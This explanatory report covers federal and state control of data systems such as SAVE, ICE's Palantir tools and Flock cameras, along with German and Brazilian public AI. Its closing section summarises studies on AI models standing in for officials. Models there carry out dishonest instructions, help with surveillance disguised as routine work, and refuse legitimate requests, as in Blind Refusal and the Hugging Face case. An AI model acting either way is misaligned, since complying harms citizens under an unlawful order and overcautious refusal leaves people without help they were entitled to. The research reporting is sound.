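USCIS controls the search, and the states decide what to do about the people it flags. The administration's chief Supreme Court lawyer, John Sauer, relied on this division in court, arguing that SAVE "does not disqualify any voter" and that the states were responsible for any harm, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database*.

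States responded differently. According to Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026), Utah sent ballots listing only federal races to more than 4,000 voters because SAVE had flagged them and they had not answered the state's letters. North Carolina wrote to nearly 1,400 flagged voters two days before early voting began, but its elections board confirmed that all citizens could still vote while it looked into their cases. Alaska's elections office marked more than 3,000 people inactive when it wrote to ask whether they were citizens, and later restored hundreds of them.

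Sauer told the Supreme Court that SAVE had flagged 28,635 people out of more than 65 million, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). That is about 0.04 per cent. Some of the people it flags are citizens, partly because immigration files can be out of date for people who have been naturalised. In Travis County, Texas, at least 10 per cent and perhaps 21 per cent of the 97 people flagged were citizens, according to UA.News' *US Supreme Court allows states to use SAVE database*.

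A very accurate system can still produce a list with many errors if it is looking for something rare. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one registered voter in 10,000 is not a citizen and the system catches all of them. If it also wrongly flags one citizen in 10,000, half the people on its list will be citizens, even though it classifies 99.99 per cent of voters correctly. When 25 states rely on one database, an outdated federal file can cause the same mistake in all of them.

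In June 2026 a federal judge in Washington, Sparkle Sooknanan, blocked the expanded version of SAVE. She found that it broke privacy law and that officials had used citizenship data they knew to be unreliable. The older version could continue. Michael Morley, an election law professor, objected that under the ruling the government would give states less accurate information than it could, according to Votebeat's *Judge blocks feds from using immigration database to check voter eligibility* (2026).

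Some states wanted the new features enough to hold the federal government to a settlement that promised them. A judge in Florida ordered the government to restore the features for four states, according to *Here We Go Again* (2026), a conservative opinion piece in RedState that criticises Sooknanan's ruling.

On 25 September the Supreme Court voted six to three to let the expanded system resume while the case continues. The majority thought the government would probably win, because immigration law requires it to answer states that ask about a voter's citizenship. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting, thought the danger of burdening or disenfranchising even a few lawful voters outweighed any harm to the government. The 90-day ban on systematic removals was already in force, so the ruling's main effects may come later.

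### Voter rolls, food aid and health records

The Justice Department has had little success forcing unwilling states to hand over their complete voter rolls, which contain confidential details such as Social Security numbers. It has sued 30 states and Washington, DC. According to ProPublica's *How Judges Eviscerated Trump’s DOJ Voter Data Lawsuits* (2026), the first seven suits relied on election laws that require states to keep accurate rolls, and judges found that those laws gave the department no right to copies.

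Another 19 suits relied on a 1960 civil rights law that lets federal officials inspect registration records. Congress passed it because southern officials were hiding or destroying evidence that they had kept Black people from voting. Judges ruled that the law covers documents voters submit but not lists that states compile themselves. Trump had appointed eight of the 26 judges who had issued final rulings by mid-October.

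In June, a federal appeals court also rejected the demand for Michigan's voter roll (Harding 2026, *Trump admin loses again in bid for Michigan voter rolls*). After Delaware won in November, a lawyer for voters in the case counted 28 district courts that had ruled against the department (WHYY, *Judge rejects feds’ attempt to obtain Delaware’s private voting data*).

But at least 16 states have given the department their rolls or promised to, and many have uploaded theirs to SAVE. So friendly states, at least, have voluntarily given the federal government much of the information it could not win in court.

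The states divided similarly over food aid data. In 2025 the US Department of Agriculture asked them for personal data on everyone who had applied for or received SNAP benefits, and threatened to withhold money for running the programme. At least 27 states complied, according to WBHM's *At least 27 states turned over sensitive data about food stamp recipients*. Another 21 states and Washington, DC, refused and sued.

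Judge Maxine Chesney found that the Department of Agriculture's demand for SNAP data was probably unlawful and barred the department from cutting the states' funds. The department renewed its demand in November 2025 with a protocol for protecting the data, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. United States Department of Agriculture*. Chesney issued a second order in February 2026, as JURIST's *US federal court blocks SNAP funding cuts* reported. But in August a judge declined to stop separate federal suits over data from Kentucky, Michigan, Minnesota and Pennsylvania, according to *States, D.C. Can’t Enjoin 4 USDA SNAP Data Suits Despite Issue Overlap* (Mealey's, 2026).

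States had a weaker position over Medicaid, because they already send the federal government detailed records to get federal funding for the program. The federal agency that runs Medicaid had long refused to give patients' data to ICE for immigration enforcement, but it began sharing the data in June 2025, according to *CA v. HHS Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part* (2025). The agency did not need any governor's approval, and the states could only sue.

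They won some limits in a December 2025 ruling, which lets ICE receive the address, phone number, date of birth, immigration status and Medicaid number of people who are in the country illegally, but not wider health information, according to Axios' *Trump administration can share certain Medicaid information with ICE, judge rules* (2025). The sharing could resume on 6 January 2026. In September the judge, Vince Chhabria, confirmed that people with valid visas were protected, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*.

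The Economic Policy Institute's *HHS shares personal information on Medicaid recipients with immigration enforcement agency* notes that people enrolling in Medicaid had previously been told their information would not be used for immigration enforcement. A state caseworker who repeated that promise could not keep it. Once the file reached Washington, it was too late for a local official to refuse, as with the fingerprints in Secure Communities.

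### How immigration agencies analyse the data

ICE also uses AI to search this kind of information. In April 2025 it agreed to pay the data analysis company Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system for choosing whom to arrest and following cases through to deportation. Palantir also built ELITE, which shows possible targets on a map and scores how likely each person is to live at a given address. The news site 404 Media reported in January 2026 that ELITE's sources for addresses included the federal health department.

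Much of this is still data matching. But the Department of Homeland Security's inventory of its AI uses, published the same month, lists ELITE, which can extract addresses from documents such as warrants, and a tool that uses language models to summarise and translate tips from the public. ICE officers also have a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that tries to identify people from photographs of their faces.

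A county cannot switch any of these systems off, because ICE bought them and its own officers use them. A state can restrict the data it supplies, but not the data ICE gets from other federal agencies or commercial brokers. Of the tools now in use, these come closest to the substitution that worried the writers on AI and central power, because they do some of the work of finding people that ICE once left to local jails.

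### Cities that left Flock

Flock Safety, a company in Atlanta, sells cameras to local police that use image recognition to read licence plates and note a car's make and colour. Flock normally stores the pictures for 30 days, and each city chooses which other police forces may search its pictures. Police like the network because they can use it to follow a stolen car across city and state lines.

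The same feature lets officials elsewhere get around a city's rules. In May 2025 a sheriff's officer in Johnson County, Texas, searched for a woman who had had an abortion, using cameras across the country, including some in Illinois and Washington State, where abortion is legal. The sheriff said his office was worried about her safety. 404 Media also found that local police had run searches for ICE, so immigration officers could benefit from the network without their own contract.

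Federal agencies sometimes had direct access as well. In August 2025 Illinois's secretary of state, Alexi Giannoulias, said an audit had found that Customs and Border Protection could search plate data from his state, despite a state law against sharing it for immigration enforcement. Flock admitted to running trials with federal agencies and suspended the trials. In Mountain View, California, the police chief switched off the cameras in February 2026 after learning that federal agencies had searched the city's data in 2024 through a nationwide setting that the city had not approved.

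Some cities ended their Flock contracts more easily than others. Austin let its contract lapse in 2025. After Evanston, Illinois, cancelled its contract, Flock took down most of its cameras and then put them back up. The city sent a legal demand for their removal and covered them in the meantime.

By February 2026 at least 30 places had deactivated their Flock cameras or cancelled their contracts, fewer than 1 per cent of the more than 5,000 communities the company says it serves. Residents of a city that leaves may still drive past a neighbouring town's cameras on the way to work.

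These cities each chose Flock and signed their own contracts, but together they built a network that federal agencies could search. Local purchasing therefore does not guarantee that information stays local.

### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on most state AI regulation from a budget bill. Later that month Trump's AI Action Plan again called for limits on state regulation, as The Hill noted. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome.

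A president cannot repeal a state's law by executive order, so the task force must persuade a judge that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. The order also called for a proposed national law that would replace many state rules but keep those on state governments' own purchase and use of AI.

If Congress followed that plan, a state could still decide what AI its welfare offices use, even if it could no longer regulate private companies' use of the same product. But it might find fewer suitable products to buy, because developers would have less reason to build in the safeguards that state law had once required.

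### Germany's shared platform and police software

Germany's federal digital ministry plans to offer a common set of technology, the Deutschland-Stack, to all levels of government by 2028. It is meant to include cloud computing, digital identity and AI services built to shared standards, so that a state or town does not have to develop everything itself. The stack is still being built, and it is not yet clear who would hold all the logs or be able to switch off a state's access.

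Germany's federal government and 16 states coordinate their technology through the IT Planning Council, where the states have a say in common standards. A binding decision on those standards normally needs the votes of the federal government and at least 11 states, and those states must account for two thirds of the states' share of the funding. The states have less freedom over how the public reaches government services online, because since 2017 the constitution has let federal law govern that.

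German states have also bought or built their own AI. Baden-Württemberg developed an assistant called F13 with the German company Aleph Alpha, and published its code in 2025 so that others could use it. Dataport, Hamburg's public technology provider, developed an assistant called LLMoin for the city and can supply it to neighbouring states. These assistants help officials draft and summarise texts, and belong to state governments or bodies that states control.

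German states disagree most about Palantir's police software, which combines data from separate databases to show connections between people, addresses and vehicles. Hesse has used it since 2017, and North Rhine-Westphalia and Bavaria followed. Other states objected to depending on an American company for such sensitive work, or to searching the data of people who were not suspects.

In February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that laws in Hesse and Hamburg let the police analyse data on too little suspicion. It warned that self-learning software would pose particular risks. Bavaria says its version of Palantir's software uses no AI, so police search software is not necessarily AI just because Palantir supplies it.

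Bavaria led the purchase, and its 2022 contract let other states and the federal government buy the software without a new tender. Nancy Faeser, then federal interior minister, decided against using it in 2023. Baden-Württemberg's police signed up in March 2025, before the state had a law allowing them to use it. Its parliament passed one that November after a dispute between the governing parties.

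Bavaria's police run Palantir's software in their own data centre, and a German research institute examined the code and found no backdoor, so a federal minister cannot switch the software off. Palantir could cause problems by stopping updates, and a state whose detectives had relied on the software for years would struggle to replace it quickly.

### Brazil's rules for AI in state courts

Brazil has gone furthest in putting AI used by subnational officials under national rules, but only in the courts. The National Council of Justice supervises judges across the country, including those of the 26 states and the Federal District. The president of the Supreme Court leads it and most of its 15 members are judges, so it is a national authority that the country's president does not command. When judges' associations challenged it in 2005, the Supreme Court upheld its powers over state courts.

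The state court of Rondônia developed Sinapses, a platform for training and storing AI models, and Brazil's National Council of Justice then adopted it for national use. Courts can share models on the platform, so a small state need not train its own to sort incoming cases. Sharing could also spread a model's errors to every court that adopts it.

In March 2025 the council issued new rules, Resolution 615, which also cover systems that generate text. Courts must register their AI on Sinapses, assess its risks and keep judges responsible for decisions. They may not use AI to predict from a person's traits whether they will commit a crime, and they must stop using a system if they cannot remove a discriminatory bias from it. A national committee can change the risk category a court has given its system.

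State courts can still develop or buy their own systems. Pernambuco's court built one called Elis to sort tax collection cases. A judge whose court provides no text-generating AI may subscribe to one privately, subject to conditions on confidential data and training. A national register of models therefore leaves a great deal of local choice. A judge who disagrees with a model's draft can write a different judgment, though a judge with thousands of pending cases may be tempted to accept the draft.

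The council could use its powers to protect defendants from a biased system in one state's courts. It could also require every state court to use a system that favoured the national government, but Resolution 615 does not do so.

### Purchases by states and cities

American states and cities can also get good terms without relying on Washington. San José, California, and other local governments started the GovAI Coalition in 2023, and more than 850 public agencies had joined by 2025. The coalition publishes a model AI policy, a fact sheet for sellers to explain how they trained and tested a product, and standard contract terms. These help a small town with only a part-time lawyer ask for protections it would otherwise miss, and sellers are more likely to agree when hundreds of other customers want the same protections.

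Each agency in the coalition signs its own contract and can change the template. The coalition does not run or buy an AI system for its members. States also buy technology together through NASPO ValuePoint, in which one state leads the negotiations and others can join the resulting contract. This gives them some of the bargaining power of a national buyer without going through a federal agency.

Large states can buy AI on their own. In February 2026 Massachusetts announced that it would introduce ChatGPT in stages for nearly 40,000 executive-branch employees. Many states had been preparing for years. According to PYMNTS's *Washington Opens AI Sandbox for Federal Agencies*, 92 per cent of states in a 2024 survey by the National Association of State Chief Information Officers and McKinsey had general rules for AI like ChatGPT in place or in preparation, though having rules does not show that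 anyone is using the technology.

Local contracts give officials more control over data and how the model is used than over the model itself. If hundreds of cities buy ChatGPT separately, OpenAI can still change the model for all of them. Shared contract terms can require the company to give notice of a change, but they leave every city relying on the same model. A coalition could encourage its members to use different ones, though this would reduce their bargaining power.

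The table compares the systems that are already running. It leaves out the Deutschland-Stack, since these arrangements are not settled.

| System | Signs the contract or agreement | Sets the permitted uses | Holds data and logs | Can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that a state buys at the OneGov discount | State and seller | State, within the contract terms | Usually the seller, on the state's behalf | State or seller; GSA can remove the listing |
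| USAi, for federal agencies only | GSA and the agency | GSA and the agency | GSA, at least for usage records | GSA |
| SAVE | State and USCIS | USCIS for searches; the state for what follows | USCIS for searches; the state for its voter roll | State for its own use; USCIS or a court for everyone |
| ELITE | ICE and Palantir | ICE | ICE | ICE |
| Flock | City or police force and Flock | City, through its sharing settings | Flock, on the city's behalf | City or Flock |
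| Palantir in Bavaria | State police and Palantir | State law and the police | State police | State police |
| AI in Brazilian state courts | State court, if it buys the system | Court, under national rules | Court, with a national register | Court; national rules can require it |

The American federal government controls SAVE and ELITE, but neither administers a state's programmes. The AI that states can buy at a federal discount might, but the state keeps most of the control over it.

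States could come to use a federal system even without a law requiring it. Since October 2026 the federal government has paid a quarter of the cost of running SNAP in each state, down from half, so states have more reason to look for cheaper ways to process applications. If a future federal service were much cheaper than anything a state could buy itself, and came with funding for states that adopted it, many governors would probably accept. To leave later, a state would need its own copy of the files, another system that could read them, and enough experienced caseworkers to keep benefits going during the change.

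## Experiments on AI models in the place of officials

If an AI model did a registrar's paperwork, responsibility for refusing an improper order might fall to the model. Researchers have compared how often people and models carry out dishonest instructions, and have measured how often different models make the same mistake. None of the experiments described here put a model in a real public office.

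### Dishonest instructions

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, gave people and AI models the same instructions to cheat. In the main task, a die-rolling game, participants saw ten rolls in private and earned one cent for each point they reported, so reporting all sixes earned the most.

In one experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for someone else to do the reporting, and 975 others were recruited to carry them out. Four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) received the same instructions. A repeat of the experiment used a tax. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare their earnings, and 35 per cent of what they declared went to the Red Cross.

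People carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The models carried out about 60 per cent in the tax task and 95 per cent in the die game. In the die game, Köbis and colleagues also gave the models instructions written for humans, and gave humans instructions written for the models. The gap remained, so differences in wording don't explain it.

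The researchers then added safeguards to the models' instructions, ranging from a general reminder about fairness and integrity to an outright ban on misreporting the die. Some went into the standing instructions that a system's operator sets, and others at the end of each request. Most reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. The ban worked best, and was more effective at the end of the request than in the standing instructions. A county could not write a separate ban for every improper order it might receive. And if the contract let the national government set the system's permitted uses, that government could delete the bans.

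People also cheated more when they didn't have to tell a machine exactly what to report. In two experiments with about 1,400 participants, 95 per cent of those who reported their own die rolls were honest. About 75 per cent were honest when they had to tell a machine which number to report for each roll, but only about 15 per cent were when they could set a dial between accuracy and profit. A ministry could similarly tell a system to remove as many ineligible voters as possible. A clerk who is ordered to break the law can show the order to a judge, but here there would be no such order to show.

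All four models are now old, but newer ones aren't necessarily safer, since GPT-4, the oldest of the four, responded best to the safeguards. The human results are also a poor guide to how officials would behave. The participants were strangers playing for small sums, with no voters to answer to, no oath to keep and no reason to fear prosecution. Holding real office could make someone more or less likely to refuse, and Antwerp's police rounded up the city's Jewish residents even though they knew the city.

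### Requests to undermine democracy

In *The Dictatorship Eval* (2026), Stanford political scientist Andrew Hall tested newer models on requests closer to those that worry writers on AI and central power. He based his 138 scenarios on the methods of past authoritarian governments, such as mass surveillance and disinformation. In March 2026 he gave them to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2.

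Claude and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini resisted most. Grok complied with half and DeepSeek with nearly 80 per cent. But when the requests were for routine technical work that served the same kinds of purpose, all five models complied almost every time, although the purpose was easy to see. This second result matters more for public administration, because an official who wanted to misuse a welfare system would be more likely to ask for a small change to it than to announce a plan for repression.

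Hall used AI models to score the answers and had not yet compared a sample of their scores with human ratings or submitted the work for peer review. The models he tested also had no job to do, no legal duties, and no county records or court orders to check a request against.

Newer models seem to resist more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 includes a measure inspired by Hall's test, which covers help with coups, election tampering and politically motivated surveillance. The company reports that the model cooperated with misuse of all kinds much less than comparable earlier models, though it still occasionally helped with extreme requests. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax*, a commentator's post, copies scores from a July version of Hall's test. Claude Fable 5 resisted 91 per cent of the scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol 85 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 12 per cent. The post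 gives inconsistent results for another model, so its figures are only a rough guide. But the gaps are so large that a county's protection could depend mainly on which model the buyer chose.

All these results concern models as companies sell them. Hall argued in his newsletter, Free Systems, that the head of an AI company or a powerful government official will always be able to get around a model's safeguards. A national government could also buy the model that refuses the fewest requests.

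Hall also presents a case against refusal. A request to "streamline" the moderation of online content could be ordinary administration or censorship, and the model often can't distinguish the two. If companies decide which government requests their models will refuse, they can overrule people whom voters elected. He thinks both sides are partly right. An elected clerk's refusal has the advantage that the county's voters can remove her if they think she was wrong, which they can't do with an AI company.

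In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) studied requests that are less obviously wrong. They wrote 576 messages from users who wanted to gain power, reduce someone else's, or take someone else's for themselves, and sent them to 24 models from American and Chinese developers. The models refused 3 per cent of requests to gain power at nobody's expense and 24 per cent of requests to take it from others. For requests to take power, the refusal rate rose from 14 per cent when one person would lose it to 41 per cent when a whole society would.

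That pattern is somewhat reassuring, but taking power isn't always improper, since anyone who runs against an incumbent is trying to do it. The most cautious model refused 35 per cent of the requests about power and the least cautious refused 1 per cent. Models that refused many of these requests also tended to refuse unrelated ones, so general caution probably explains much of the difference.

Asking a model for its opinions would be a poor substitute for such tests. In *AuAu* (2026), all 17 models agreed substantially with authoritarian statements in psychological questionnaires but gave authoritarian responses much less often in realistic tasks.

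### Refusing the local official

A model can also refuse to help the person who wants to resist. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, used AI to generate 1,290 cases in which someone wants help breaking a rule, including rules made by national and local governments. In some cases the rule was fair. In the others it was unjust or absurd, came from someone with no authority to make it, or deserved an exception in that person's case. The models, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, refused 75 per cent of the requests in this second group. They often engaged with what was wrong with the rule but still refused.

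The study left out people who wanted to write a complaint or consult a lawyer. A model that refused to help someone evade a rule might still have told Amador County's clerk whether the Justice Department's letter had any legal force.

Philosophy of Computing's *Blind Refusal*, a newsletter post about the study, points out that the study's result and Hall's are worse in combination. Models tend to carry out authoritarian orders and also decline to help people resist them. An official whose office depended on such a model could find that it carried out the central government's orders but refused to help her oppose them.

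Refusals can also follow a government's political priorities. China requires AI companies to restrict content that threatens state power or social stability. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu) found that models developed there refuse political questions substantially more often than models developed elsewhere. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with requests that were identical except for one detail at a time. Chinese-developed models refused more often when the request concerned China rather than another country. They also refused more often to help people organise than to help them express an opinion, even when the people wanted to organise peacefully in support of the government.

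Madison's plan required neighbouring states to organise, so such a model would have been little help to them. A mayor who asked it to draft a joint statement with other mayors might not get one.

Liu and colleagues can't tell whether regulation caused the pattern, because Chinese models also differ from others in their training data and design. They note that copying a model also copies any restriction in its weights, the numbers it learns during training. A city abroad that ran a free Chinese model on its own computers could therefore import the restriction. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, reports a related pattern in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The ten commercial models it tested through Google and Microsoft refused 34 per cent of requests for political criticism about restrictive countries, compared with 14 per cent about permissive ones.

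### Shared mistakes

If offices used models from different companies, one model might refuse an order that another had let through. How much this helps depends on how different the models are. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. One set of results covered 71 models and about 14,000 questions with three wrong answers each. Choosing at random among the wrong answers would have produced a match a third of the time, but the models matched 60 per cent of the time. In another set, with 349 models, they matched 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent by chance.

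Models from the same company tended to agree more. More accurate models did too, even when their companies and designs differed. A government that bought several of the best models would therefore get less variety than it might expect from the number of suppliers.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tests models on legal questions, which is closer to an official's work. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. The best model answered 90.5 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 84.3 per cent for a majority vote among 15 models. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions.

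These figures give some idea of the benefit of using different models. If every office relied on the best model, they would all be wrong on 9.5 per cent of the questions. That share would fall to 1.6 per cent if the offices divided the models among themselves, although more offices would be wrong on a typical question because the other models are less accurate. Dividing the models is worthwhile if one correct refusal is enough to expose an unlawful order. The benefit disappears if the offices pool their answers and follow the majority.

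Even 1.6 per cent is far more than independent errors would produce, because fifteen models that were each wrong a fifth of the time, independently of one another, would almost never all be wrong at once. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) had found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong.

These studies measured wrong answers, and their findings may not apply to refusals. Claude and DeepSeek could make many of the same mistakes about the law and still respond very differently to an improper order, as they did in Hall's test.

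### One model or several in fifty offices

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, in which many employers rank the same applicants for the same job and each interviews the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked people at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. If all 20 used one model that always gave the same ranking, 75 per cent would get none, because every employer would interview the same people.

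Fifty county offices that all used one model would share both its errors and any change to its instructions. If they used similar models from several suppliers, they would still share many errors, but nobody could change all the models with one instruction. Using several suppliers therefore protects better against tampering than against shared errors.

A shared model would have to refuse 83 per cent of the time to do as well as the five independent officials in the earlier example, who each refused 30 per cent of the time. Experiments by Köbis and colleagues suggest that a model might refuse less often than people do. The table applies the compliance rates from these experiments to five offices that receive the same improper order.

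| Who handles the order | Chance that each complies | Chance that nobody refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Five people deciding independently | 25–40% | 0.1–1% |
| Five models deciding independently | 60–95% | 8–77% |
| One shared model | 60–95% | 60–95% |

Nobody knows how often real officials would comply. The figures for people are probably too optimistic, because officials are not fully independent of one another. Results for similar models from different companies would probably fall between those for the independent models and those for the shared one. Using different models helps much less if every model is very obedient. At 95 per cent compliance, five independent models would all let the order through about three times out of four.

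Using a variety of models has another benefit in places with several languages. Martorell and colleagues tested their requests in eight languages and found that each model refused much more often in some languages than in others, but these differences largely cancelled out across models. A single national system would apply one model's differences between languages to everybody.

A model's refusal may also do less than a clerk's to encourage other offices to refuse, because only the user sees it, as Liu and colleagues point out. Napa County's registrar refused publicly, so officials elsewhere could follow his example.

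A shared model could also refuse a lawful order in every office at once. Suppose a court orders five counties to restore voters whom they wrongly removed, and a model has a one-in-ten chance of mistaking this for election tampering and refusing. If the counties used five independent models, the order would be refused in all five once in 100,000 cases, compared with once in ten if they shared one model. People would probably notice this sooner than wrongful obedience, because the work would stop. But a county that had kept no experienced clerks could do little except wait for someone to change the model.

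Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had a similar problem after AI agents attacked its systems in July 2026. Live in the Future quotes the company as saying that safeguards on commercial models blocked its investigation because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face did the analysis with GLM 5.2, a Chinese model it ran on its own computers. A county that relied on one national system for everything would have no other model to use.
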